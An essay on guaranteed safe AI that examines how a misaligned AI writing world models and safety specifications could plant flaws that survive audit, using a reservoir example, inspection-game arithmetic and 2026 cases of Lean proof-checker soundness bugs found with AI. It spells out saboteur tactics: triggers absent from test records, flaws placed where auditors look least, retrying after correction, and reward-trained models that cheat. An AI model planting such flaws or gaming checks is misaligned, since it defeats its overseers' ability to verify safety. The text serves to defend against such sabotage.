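# Sabotage of Safety Specifications and World Models by the AI That Writes Them

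## What a safety proof rests on and who writes it

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for making powerful AI systems safe by mathematical proof. Such a system comes with a quantitative guarantee, which is a proof that its actions will stay within stated limits or that the probability of breaking them is no higher than a stated value. Proof is appealing because it also covers situations that nobody tested. Testers can try only some of the situations a system will meet, and a sufficiently capable system might recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts.

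A safety proof holds only within a mathematical description of the world, and only against a mathematical statement of what counts as safe. An engineer can write both by hand for an autopilot, but for an AI system that deals with whole economies or ecosystems, proponents of such proofs expect AI to do much of the writing. If that AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims the people responsible for it did not intend and would reject, it could plant an error in the description or the statement and choose one that is likely to get past review. Every step of the resulting proof would be valid, yet the system it cleared for use could still do the harm the proof was supposed to rule out.

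### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" and defined it by three components that together produce the guarantee. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. At best, the verifier produces a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a small program can check, so nobody has to trust whoever found the proof.

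A safety proof needs a world model because most of what people care about happens outside the computer. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without one, a verifier can establish only relations between a system's inputs and outputs, such as which command it sends for a given sensor reading. To establish that nobody gets hurt, the verifier also needs a description of what the commands do. The definition therefore requires the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation, meaning that it is simplified but allows every behavior the real system can show, and possibly more. For example, a modeler who cannot predict how a person will react to a robot can include a broad set of possible reactions and require a proof that holds for all of them. If the model leaves out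 a real behavior, a proof is easier to find but doesn't cover that behavior.

### A reservoir with two gates

Take a reservoir behind a dam, where an AI controller decides each day how much water to release through two gates. One line describes the water level:

h(t+1) = h(t) + [ q(t) − a(t)·u(t) − b(t)·v(t) ] / S

Here h(t) is the water level on day t, q(t) is the volume of water that flows in that day, and S is the reservoir's surface area. The controller chooses u(t) and v(t), the volumes to release through the first and second gates. Gates can jam, so a(t) equals 1 on a day when the first gate works and 0 on a day when it stays shut, and b(t) does the same for the second. Inflow and gate failures are random, and the world model includes a probability distribution for them. The specification requires that the probability of h(t) rising above the crest of the dam on at least one day of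 the year not exceed 1 in 10,000.

A proof about this controller is a conditional statement. If the level follows the equation, and if the inflow and the failures follow the distributions that the modeler wrote down, then the dam overflows with probability at most 1 in 10,000 a year. The verifier establishes this conditional, but checking the proof cannot show whether the river behaves as the conditional assumes.

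A single false clause in that first half can make a system far more dangerous than its proof implies. Dalrymple and colleagues recall the usual calculation for redundant parts, in which two components that each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and fail independently, fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Suppose the reservoir faces one dangerous flood a year, one working gate is enough to cope with it, and each gate jams in one flood out of a hundred. If the failures are independent, both gates jam in one flood out of 10,000, and the controller just meets its limit. But if both gates draw their power from the same line, and nearly every jam comes from a failure of that line, both gates jam together in nearly one flood out of a hundred. The dam is then close to a hundred times more dangerous than the specification permits, even though every step of the proof is valid.

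Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for allowing for error in the world model. If a specification runs over n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the reservoir model is wrong on one day in a million, this lower bound is about 0.99964 over a year of 365 steps. Possible model error alone then accounts for a risk of roughly 1 in 2,700, more than three times the total risk that the specification allows. The proof does not supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it, typically from how well the model has predicted past records. That comparison is weaker evidence if the model's author knew which records the auditors would use.

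### Where AI writes and people audit

A hydrologist could write the reservoir model unaided, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can write a sufficiently accurate model entirely by hand when an AI system interacts with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. They look to machine learning for help, and rank the possible approaches on scales by how much safety each would give if it succeeded.

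| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by asking whether it gives enough credence to specific human-made models |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly produced with machine learning, which human experts audit in full |
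| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system |
| 2 | A text in natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written specifications for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize |
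| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks linking some human concepts to physical states |
| 5 | Specifications composed of parts that AI synthesizes and people audit, every one of them |
| 6 | Hand-written specifications for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalize |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

The reservoir's overflow limit is at specification level 3 because a person can write it in a sentence and translate the sentence into symbols. At world-model level 3 and specification level 5, AI may do the writing and people audit it. AI also does some of the writing at neighboring levels, where people check it less thoroughly. At world-model level 2, people compare what the machine has learned with models they already know, without reading it through. At specification level 4, they can read the logic, but a neural network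 determines what a word like "person" refers to in the world.

A language model can write a world model as a probabilistic program, which makes random choices so that each run represents a possible course of events. Dalrymple and colleagues place the resulting world model at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far people audit it, so further review can move an unchanged file up the scale. Because the scale ranks approaches on the assumption that they succeed, placing a world model at level 3 presupposes that the auditors found any flaws there were to find.

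Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be the main difficulty with this route. That is the right concern about an author that tries to write an accurate model and falls short. But a model can also predict well on nearly every day and be wrong where it matters, as the reservoir model would be if it had the inflow exactly right but left out the power line. Dalrymple and colleagues also address the more general doubt that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the AI systems people most fear are ones that could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, so are sufficiently accurate world models. This is plausible, but it implies that the modeling skill belongs to the kind of system that the proof has to keep in check.

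### From a sketch to a funded program

AI authorship was part of the idea before the framework paper. In 2023, Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* explained a scheme by David Dalrymple, known online as "davidad", who proofread their account. Language models close to human-level general intelligence, called "modelers" in the plan, would combine scientific knowledge into one formal model covering scales from chemistry to human society. People would guide the modelers and verify the result line by line. Other language models would help people express their wishes in the model's formal language, and some would search for extreme situations in which every stated wish is satisfied but people are still unhappy.

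Kolly and Segerie mention a review of 2 million scientific papers as part of building the world model, and report that Dalrymple agreed the model would be one of humanity's most significant science projects. They also expected it to need a new programming language and a little-known branch of mathematics, infra-Bayesianism, which handles cases where nobody can justify a single probability distribution. They cite the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy as saying that three people in the world fully understood the series of articles on this theory. They list this as an obstacle to assembling a large international project. It is also an obstacle to auditing one, because an expert in epidemics or power grids who cannot read the notation has to trust someone else's account of what a line means.

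Dalrymple took the approach to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, and became the first director of its Safeguarded AI program. The program has run since mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027, with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's page *Safeguarded AI*. In its original thesis, from early 2024, the program aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and through that to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper", a procedure that lets nothing through without verification.

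ARIA changed the plan in late 2025. It had set aside £18 million for machine learning, and its *ta2 phase 2 programme solicitation call* offered the whole sum to a single organization, with applications due on 1 October 2025. Eight weeks later, ARIA announced a new direction in an interview with Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), citing the speed of frontier AI progress. It put the £18 million into tools instead, then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical infrastructure and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework paper, took over as director.

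The current plan dates from May 2026, when Ammann published version 2.0 of the program's thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. Her second reason for the change is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the program now aims to make society more resilient. The first reason matters more for the question of authorship. ARIA had planned to fund specialized AI systems that would use its tools, but it now builds the tools for whatever frontier models become available. An auditor will therefore often have to check the work of a general-purpose model whose training neither ARIA nor the auditor could influence.

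In the new thesis, "fleets" of AI agents are to produce formally verified artifacts (models, specifications, code and proofs) faster and on a larger scale than anyone has managed. Ammann describes a shared database that can require a proof with each addition an agent makes, so that every stored theorem is true, given the proof checker and its axioms. People then have little need to read the proofs themselves, but the trusted base remains, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what they think it means. Ammann writes that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must understand and audit with care.

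The same thesis also gives AI a role in writing the specifications and world models. It calls for tools that let "human-AI teams" develop them together, and for auditing aids that reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The hope is that a small human team can steer and audit a much larger fleet of AI agents. Ammann assumes that the agents can greatly speed up formal methods without anyone having to trust them blindly. But she lists how much they can help people as an open question, and says the answer still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. This matters only a little when agents search for proofs, since a bad proof fails the check, but much more when they write an assumption about inflow or gate failures, which enters the proof as a premise.

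### Three sources of a flaw

Suppose an auditor finds the clause "the two gates fail independently" in an AI-written reservoir model, but knows the gates share a power line. The clause could have got there in three ways.

The simplest explanation is carelessness. The author had no drawing of the electrical supply, or had one and missed its importance, and wrote what models of redundant parts commonly contain. Human engineers make the same mistake. Such errors occur regardless of where reviewers will look, so some fall in the parts they check and others fall elsewhere.

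A second possibility is that the author's training rewarded it for passing checks. A developer who wants an AI to produce usable world models may well score it on whether the verifier ends up with a proof. The verifier can find a proof if the gates are independent but not if they share a power line, so training favors the clause that treats them as independent. The author need not care about floods. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They apply it to the system whose behavior is to be proved safe, which may satisfy a proxy for safety without being safe. The law applies equally well to the author, with a successful proof as the proxy. Flaws that arise this way tend to collect where the checks are weak, since a flaw that a check catches earns no reward.

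Finally, the author may intend the proof to mislead. It knows about the power line and writes the false clause so that people will deploy a controller that fails in a way that serves its aims. Such an author has reason to choose a clause that engineers accept out of habit and to add a plausible justification. The acting system may be the same model as the author, in which case the author is writing the conditions for its own deployment.

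All three histories can leave the same words in the file, with the same physical result. An acting system that searches hard for profitable behavior may exploit a careless clause as thoroughly as a planted one. A controller that earns money from hydropower will keep the reservoir high if the model gives a double jam a near-zero probability.

Early writing on the subject focuses mostly on the first two sources. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss deception by an acting system that detects the features of a test environment, and they count this among the reasons for preferring proofs to tests. They suggest keeping the AI that searches for proofs below human-level capability, training it only on mathematics and computer science, and letting it interact only with a theorem prover. It would then have little knowledge of the outside world and few ways of affecting it. These restrictions are sensible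 for a prover, but they cannot be applied to an AI that writes a world model, because its task requires knowledge of the outside world.

The third worry does appear in a later comment under Kolly and Segerie's post. The commenter, a skeptic about the plan, had disagreed with Dalrymple over how much useful work people could get from relatively weak systems such as GPT-4. The commenter then wondered why this should matter, since the plan demands a proof of safety whichever system is used, but made an exception in parentheses for "getting a non-sabotaged implementation of simulations". The reasoning is compressed, but it seems to be that a proof is as good from a strong AI as from a weak one, while people have to rely on the author of a simulation of the world, and a weak author is less able to deceive them.

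Kolly and Segerie similarly hoped for help from AI systems that were almost general and "not yet too dangerous". Their plan depends on AI becoming capable enough to help before it becomes too dangerous, and the timing now looks less favorable. When ARIA explained its change of course, it wrote that AI had progressed faster than it projected and had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available. Ammann now lists as an open question whether the program should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

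## Why a planted flaw is harder to find than a mistake

The usual methods of calculating reliability from test results assume that nobody has deliberately put errors where the tests don't reach. A calculation that is sound for accidental mistakes can therefore be badly misleading when there is sabotage.

### What clean tests can establish

A world model might be wrong in only one situation out of a million. The situation in which a hidden flaw takes effect is called its trigger. If auditors test N situations drawn at random, and each has probability p of being the trigger, they would miss the flaw with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at one in a million and N at 100,000, that is about 90%. They would need about 3 million tests to have a 95% chance of hitting the trigger.

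Auditors can use the same formula to bound the failure rate after N tests without a failure. They solve (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05 to find the failure rate p that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time. The solution is close to 3/N, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100,000 clean tests, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 33,000, which doesn't rule out a flaw that causes a failure in one test in a million.

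Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to step in. They conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. The conclusion is uncertain because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of completing the test without one. At 95% confidence, the test shows only that the car averages no more than three failures per million miles. That limit applies only while driving conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them, in which case the million miles may no longer be a good guide.

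Auditors can test the reservoir model on past days. They feed each day's inflow and releases into the model and count a failure whenever the real water level fell outside the range the model allowed. Forty years of records contain about 14,600 days. If the model passes on all of them, its failure rate is below about 1 in 4,900 per day. Under the rule (1 − ε)ⁿ, that bound guarantees only a 93% chance that the model is right throughout a year. The specification allows a total risk of 1 in 10,000, so forty years without a failure is far too little evidence to support it.

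Engineers close such gaps with theory. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper understanding of civil engineering later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. In a world model, the theory consists of clauses about how water, gates and power lines work. If an AI writes those clauses, the part of the argument that goes beyond the records depends on the AI.

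All of this applies to honest mistakes too, but more testing helps against those because a mistake's trigger turns up about as often in representative tests as it does in use. Someone who plants a flaw wants its trigger to be rarer in the tests than in use. If the trigger's frequency is q in the tests and p once the system is running, the flaw escapes N tests with probability (1 − q)ᴺ, while the damage depends on p.

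Suppose past operators never let the water come within a meter of the crest, and that water pressure in that top meter makes both gates far more likely to jam. An author that knows the auditors will use the historical record can write a single jam rate for all water levels. The clause looks like a harmless simplification, and it is accurate for every day in the record. Here q is zero, so 4,000 years of such records would not reveal the flaw any more than forty would. But p may be large, because a controller that earns money from hydropower has a reason to fill the top meter.

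An AI agent that behaves well only during tests has to recognize tests as they happen. A flawed world model doesn't, because its author has already written a clause that separates the tests from the future. But that clause stays in the file, where a reader who knows about gates can question it. This helps reviewers less if part of the model is a neural network, because an author may be able to hide a trigger there cryptographically.

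### Steering toward the wrong days

For a model that is wrong with probability at most 0.00001 per step, the rule (1 − ε)ⁿ gives a guarantee of about 99.6% over 365 steps. To support that value of ε from records alone, auditors would need 300,000 days without an error, or more than 800 years. Even with those records, the guarantee still depends on an assumption about who or what decides which situations arise.

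The rule requires that on every day, whatever has happened before, the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε. Multiplying the daily chances of being right then gives a chance of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the model is right on all n days, even if errors on different days aren't independent. An ε that auditors estimate from past records meets this requirement only if future days resemble the recorded ones, but the controller's choice of releases partly determines what future days look like.

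If the new controller brings about situations where the model is wrong 1,000 times as often as they occur in the records, the daily chance of error is 1 in 100, and the one-year guarantee drops from 99.6% to about 2.6%. If the controller can bring about such a situation whenever it likes, no guarantee remains. The auditors may have measured ε correctly for the operators in the records, who kept the water low.

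Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and advise developers to assume that it will. They give this as a reason to prefer a world model to tests alone, but it is equally a reason to distrust an ε that comes from tests of the world model.

One remedy is to keep the system within conditions where people know the model is accurate. For proofs based on the laws of physics, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the specification also require the system to stay within the domain where the theories are known to hold. For the reservoir, the specification would forbid the controller to use the top meter, and the constant jam rate would then do no harm. But it is hard to list every way the future could differ from the records. Water level is an obvious one. The age of the gate motors and the price of electricity, which affects how often the controller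 opens and closes the gates, are less obvious. An AI that helps write the list knows which differences are missing from it.

### Search finds errors that nobody planted

The controller can steer toward a flaw without knowing about it. Suppose the verifier accepts 10,010 release plans for the coming year. In 10,000 of them, the dam is as safe as the model predicts. The other ten use the top meter and are dangerous, but they earn 5% more because higher water yields more electricity for the same release. Picking an accepted plan at random would give a dangerous one about once in a thousand tries, but a controller that looks for the highest earnings would pick a dangerous one every time.

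The verifier cannot rule out the dangerous plans, because they are safe according to the model. Safety limits usually make plans less effective, so a plan often does better when the model leaves out a limit by mistake. The more plans a system can compare, the more likely it is to find such an omission.

The scheme that Kolly and Segerie explained would expose the world model directly to this kind of search. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Dalrymple, writing as davidad, proposed training the central planner with the formal world model as its only source of information, though he has since called the draft largely outdated. Such a planner cannot learn from the real river that a plan is dangerous. It would find the model's errors without recognizing them as errors, because plans that rely on them score well.

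A commenter under the post summarized the hope behind the approach. The world model is a set of models, and the safety theorem has to hold in all of them. If a hostile AI proposes a harmful plan, at least one model should represent the harm, and the proof should fail. One of the obvious difficulties the commenter listed was that anything able to find a suitable policy "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". A planner with no hostile aims also creates this pressure just by searching for high scores.

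The set of models offers some protection against a planted flaw. If even one model includes the shared power line, a proof that relies on independent gates fails, so a saboteur has to leave the line out of every model. An author that writes the whole set can do this. Blending the models doesn't restore what they all leave out, because a plan's overflow risk in a blend is never higher than in the worst of the blended models. The commenter told Dalrymple that much depended on the choice of the set, and that a minimal toy example should therefore be possible. By the commenter's account, Dalrymple agreed and had it on his list of things to demonstrate.

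Some of the pressure is avoidable. Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. That protects the wording of the specification from endless optimization, but it does not protect the world model from a controller that has met the safety limit on paper and keeps optimizing. They also expect that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the acting system is good at planning. The same should hold for the world model, so one that is good enough for today's controller may be unsafe with a stronger one, even if nobody has changed it.

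Auditors can use search too. In davidad's design, some AI services look for courses of events that the world model allows but people would find very surprising. Another component simulates pessimistic futures to find ways the current plan could fail. These simulations run inside the world model, so they can reveal a bad plan but not a danger that the model leaves out. To find such a danger, it may help to run the planner before deployment and check where its best plans depart from past practice. For example, if a plan fills the top meter for the first time in forty years, someone should ask about the gates. A careful saboteur would therefore prefer a trigger that the planner is unlikely to reach until the system is in use.

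### Average and worst-case detection

Dalrymple was confident that if any of his plan's main hypotheses were false, people would notice before deployment, and the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is reasonable for honest failures, because the project stops if nobody can build an accurate world model or find a proof. But a planted flaw keeps the world model's predictions accurate whenever anyone checks them, and it makes the proof easier to find.

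His hopes for human review raise a similar problem. Under the post, he answers the objection that people judge formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long. As a reason for hope, he cites Google's codebase, which is highly reliable and has several billion lines, each reviewed by at least three people. If three reviewers each miss 30% of errors independently, fewer than 3% of errors get past all three. But most of the people who write such code want it to work, so its reliability mainly shows how well reviewers catch errors that nobody tried to hide. A saboteur looks for a flaw that all three reviewers will miss for the same reason, so their misses are no longer independent.

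The chance of catching a mistake depends on the average detection rate over all the places where one might occur, whereas the chance of catching a planted flaw depends on the rate at the place its author chooses, which may be the lowest. A small inspection game shows how much these rates can differ. Suppose a flaw could be in either the inflow statistics or the description of the power supply, and the auditor has time to examine only one of them closely. A close look finds a flaw in the inflow statistics 90% of the time, because hydrologists have good data, but finds one in the description of the power supply only 60% of the time.

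| Where the flaw is | Auditor always checks the inflow | Auditor always checks the power supply | Auditor picks at random: inflow 40%, power supply 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow statistics | 90% found | 0% found | 36% found |
| Power supply | 0% found | 60% found | 36% found |

If mistakes are equally common in both parts, the auditor finds the most by always checking the inflow, which catches 45% of them. An author that knows this puts its flaw in the power supply, where the auditor never finds it. The auditor can prevent this by choosing at random which part to check. If it checks the inflow with probability x, it finds a flaw there with probability 0.9x and a flaw in the power supply with probability 0.6(1 − x). The lower of these two probabilities is highest when they are equal, at x = 0.4. The auditor then finds a flaw 36% of the time, wherever the author puts it.

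When the auditor chooses at random which part to examine closely, the detection rate for mistakes falls from 45% to 36%, but the rate for a well-placed flaw rises from zero to 36%. Random choice also sends the auditor more often to the part where close examination works less well, so an audit team judged by the number of errors it finds will tend to return to examining the inflow.

### What could deter the author

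In this game, the author has reason to be cautious. Let G be the value to the author, by its own aims, of a flaw that survives, and L the loss if the auditor finds it. Planting a flaw is worthwhile on average if 0.64G is greater than 0.36L. If L is more than about 1.8 times G, the author does better to write an honest model.

Later edits lower that threshold. A flaw may depend on the exact form of several clauses, and an engineer who changes the model from daily to hourly steps can break it without noticing it. If this happens to one surviving flaw in five, the author's chance of success falls from 64% to about 51%, and a loss 1.4 times the gain is enough to deter it. In Dalrymple's plan, people would also have to revise the formal statements of human preferences whenever the underlying model changed. But if the same AI makes the revisions, it can use each one to repair a flaw or plant a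 new one.

An AI that plants more flaws is more likely to be caught. If it plants one in each of ten files, and the auditor has an independent 37% chance of catching each, the chance that all ten survive is about 1%. A single discovery could lead the developer to withdraw the AI and search everything else it wrote. A patient AI would probably plant one flaw, in the file that matters most, so auditors have reason to make random checks more often on files where a flaw could do more damage.

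Random checks work only if the author cannot predict them. Auditors can withhold some records from the author and choose what to examine after it has submitted its final version. Dalrymple's plan already includes a public source of verifiable random numbers for choosing among negotiated compromises, and auditors could use such a source to pick which clauses to check. The plan also includes a version-control system that records which people have reviewed each piece of the model. This record helps auditors find gaps in the review, but it also helps the author find them if the author can read it.

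The weakest point in the case for deterrence is the size of L. An auditor who finds the false jam rate may take it for carelessness, correct it and send the file back. The author then loses almost nothing and can try again. If each attempt has a 36% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one of three goes undetected is about 95%. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months may also have little to lose from being withdrawn.

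Developers could raise L by treating every serious error as possible sabotage, withdrawing the AI and reopening all its earlier work. But honest authors make serious errors too, and a developer that did this each time might soon have no AI left to write its models. A more workable rule is to reopen earlier work after any error that made a proof easier to obtain, whatever its apparent cause. This rule also covers clauses that an AI learned to write because its training rewarded successful proofs. It takes a great deal of reviewing time, and it doesn't help with a flaw that nobody finds.

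## What a proof checker settles whoever wrote the proof

A proof checker examines every step of a proof, whereas an auditor with limited time has to choose which clauses of a world model to examine. A dishonest author therefore can't hide an error in a step of the proof that goes unchecked. If the checker is correct and people give it the right statement, the author's intentions hardly matter. Neither condition is guaranteed. In 2026, people using AI found several ways to make a widely used checker accept false theorems.

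### Searching for a proof and checking it

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A user states a theorem in Lean's formal language, then writes a proof or runs *tactics*, which are programs that search for one. However the search works, it must produce a proof term, Lean's form of proof certificate. A small program called the kernel accepts the theorem only if each step in the proof term follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules.

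Suppose engineers want to prove that the reservoir never overflows as long as both gates work and the daily inflow stays below a stated maximum. An AI can propose a water level L and a rule for releasing water. The checker must then confirm three facts. The water starts at or below L, any day that begins with the water at or below L also ends with it at or below L for every permitted inflow, and L is no higher than the crest. By induction, the water never rises above the crest. Finding a suitable L may take a long search, but checking it takes little work, and a bad L proposed by the AI fails at least one of the three checks.

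George Necula applied this idea in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) to the problem of how an operating system could safely run fast code from an untrusted source. The host publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may touch only the memory assigned to it. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The host derives the formula that the proof must establish from the program itself, so it rejects a valid proof of anything else. If someone alters the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. The supplier does the hard work of finding the proof, and the host has to trust only its policy, its checker and the procedure that derives the formula.

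Dalrymple's principle for AI in a verifier makes the same division. AI should supply only heuristics, which affect how fast a solver works but not whether its answers are correct. For example, a neural network can choose which of millions of cases a solver tries next. If the network chooses badly, the search takes longer or runs out of time, but the solver never reports a false proof of safety. A hostile network can still favor some controllers by quickly finding proofs for them and stalling the search for others, but any controller that passes the checker meets the specification.

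### The trusted base of a Lean proof

A kernel's approval can mislead people even when the kernel works correctly. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in Lean's reference manual, describes increasingly strict checks, and its definition of "malicious" code includes AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. The table combines those checks with the usual precautions for compilers and hardware.

| What people have to trust | How a false result could get through | Standard check |
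|---|---|---|
| No unfinished proofs | The placeholder "sorry" fills a gap in some distant lemma | List the axioms; the placeholder appears as one |
| Added axioms | The author declares a false statement as an axiom | List the axioms; only Lean's three standard ones should appear |
| Lean's compiler | A tactic runs compiled code and takes the answer as proved | List the axioms; this shortcut adds one |
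| The build process | Code in the proof files tampers with Lean while it runs | Build in a sandbox, export the proof and check it outside |
| The kernel | A bug lets an invalid step through | Check again with independently written kernels |
| The theorem's statement and definitions | The author proves a different theorem from the one people wanted | Compare it with an agreed statement |
| The checker's own compiler, and the hardware | The running program differs from its source, or a bit flips in memory | Run different checkers on different machines |

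The build process is on the list because a Lean file can extend the language, and extensions can run arbitrary code while Lean reads the file. Two practitioners who sign as Max and Thomas point out in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) that an extension can even replace the command that declares a theorem, so the text no longer means what a reader expects. A tool named comparator guards against this. People write the theorem statement in a separate file, and comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the computer, and exports the proof as data that cannot run code. Outside the sandbox, comparator has the kernel check this data and confirms that the proved theorem matches the statement people wrote.

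On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to 17 million lines of Lean. One day later, too soon for anyone to have read it all, the communities around Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, expressed full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their grounds were that the formal statement is right, the code compiles, it proves that statement, and several checkers accept the proof. None of these checks requires anyone to understand the proof's new ideas.

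The mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorem depended only on the three standard axioms. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in the programming language Rust, accepted the whole proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. The copies of Mathlib's 8,322 files were identical to the official ones, so nobody had changed a definition there. The statement of the theorem takes only a few lines and requires every zero of the zeta function to have real part 1/2, apart from a known series of exceptions. People have to read those lines and the definitions behind them, but they don't have to read the 17 million lines that the machine checks.

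Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an AI coding tool that could have reported the results dishonestly. But anyone can repeat the checks, because Sutherland published the exported proof, the commands and a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people compiled the code themselves and obtained the same exported file.

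The Riemann hypothesis is a favorable case because experts had already vetted its formal statement. The specification for a new reservoir controller hasn't been vetted in this way. If an AI wrote it, comparing the theorem with the specification only confirms that the AI proved what it wrote.

### False theorems that passed in 2026

A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. One is enough to prove anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found very few such bugs in Lean for many years. Then AI models became good at finding them, and the number found in Lean and other proof assistants spiked briefly in 2026.

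Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July in *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The bug worked only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator. The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirm that this bug could get past comparator as well.

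The bug concerned data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel translates such a type into a simpler one and checks the result. The translation dropped any parameter that the type's values didn't use, so the kernel never checked it. A hostile program could put a malformed expression there and derive a contradiction from it. The developers' account, which the forum user skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains why the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. That version did check the dropped parameter, but an unrelated bug made it accept this particular malformed expression. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the kernel bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda report.

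A single proof therefore exploited two different errors in two separately written programs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its treatment of these types is a port of the official code. Checkers that copy from one another can fail together. Ordinary testing is also weak at catching these bugs. Mario Carneiro explains in *Lean4Lean* (2024) that soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer never considered that an error was possible, and so didn't test.

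The Lean team pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report and then searched for related problems. The notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, list five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could get past comparator unless the user also ran an independent checker. The developers turned the false Collatz proof into a permanent test for all checkers. In the results of Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, 15 of 19 programs reject the proof, including the current official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. An old version of Lean still accepts it. Several of the 15 seem from their names to be based on nanoda, so there are probably fewer than 15 independent designs.

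A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed in September, and this time the kernel was not at fault. The security company Trail of Bits found the cause while using GPT-5.6 and describes it in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). When a program reads one byte of a text at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition returns an empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire text. Combining the two results proves that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction Fermat's theorem follows at once. A proof can use the compiled result only through an extra axiom, which appears in the proof's axiom list. Alpöge's proof used Lean 4.33.1, which still had this mismatch, but its axiom list shows that it didn't rely on compiled results.

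Fixing bugs one at a time leaves the unknown ones in place. Breitner's remedy is con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary mathematics can prove its own consistency. Con-leche checked the whole Riemann proof in just over three minutes on 64 threads. A hostile author can't count on an undiscovered mistake in the design of a checker verified this way.

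Practitioners still disagree about how much a proof checker could miss. Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-written Lean proof will pass comparator, attract the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and take at least 48 hours to be found flawed. Max thinks one will, because developers increasingly train AI by rewarding it for proofs that Lean accepts, and such training has repeatedly produced models that cheat. Thomas expects experts to find the flaw sooner, because an exploit has to reach them as inert data, which they can inspect in many ways. For example, writing out the malformed Collatz type as ordinary source code and loading it again produces an error before the code reaches the kernel.

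Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked. This is reassuring about current agents but is weak evidence about an author that has a reason to wait for an important proof. Thomas's side looks stronger on kernel bugs now that verified checkers are in use. But Max also wins if the flaw is a subtly wrong theorem statement, a possibility Thomas concedes having analyzed less.

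### When the source is clean and the compiler is not

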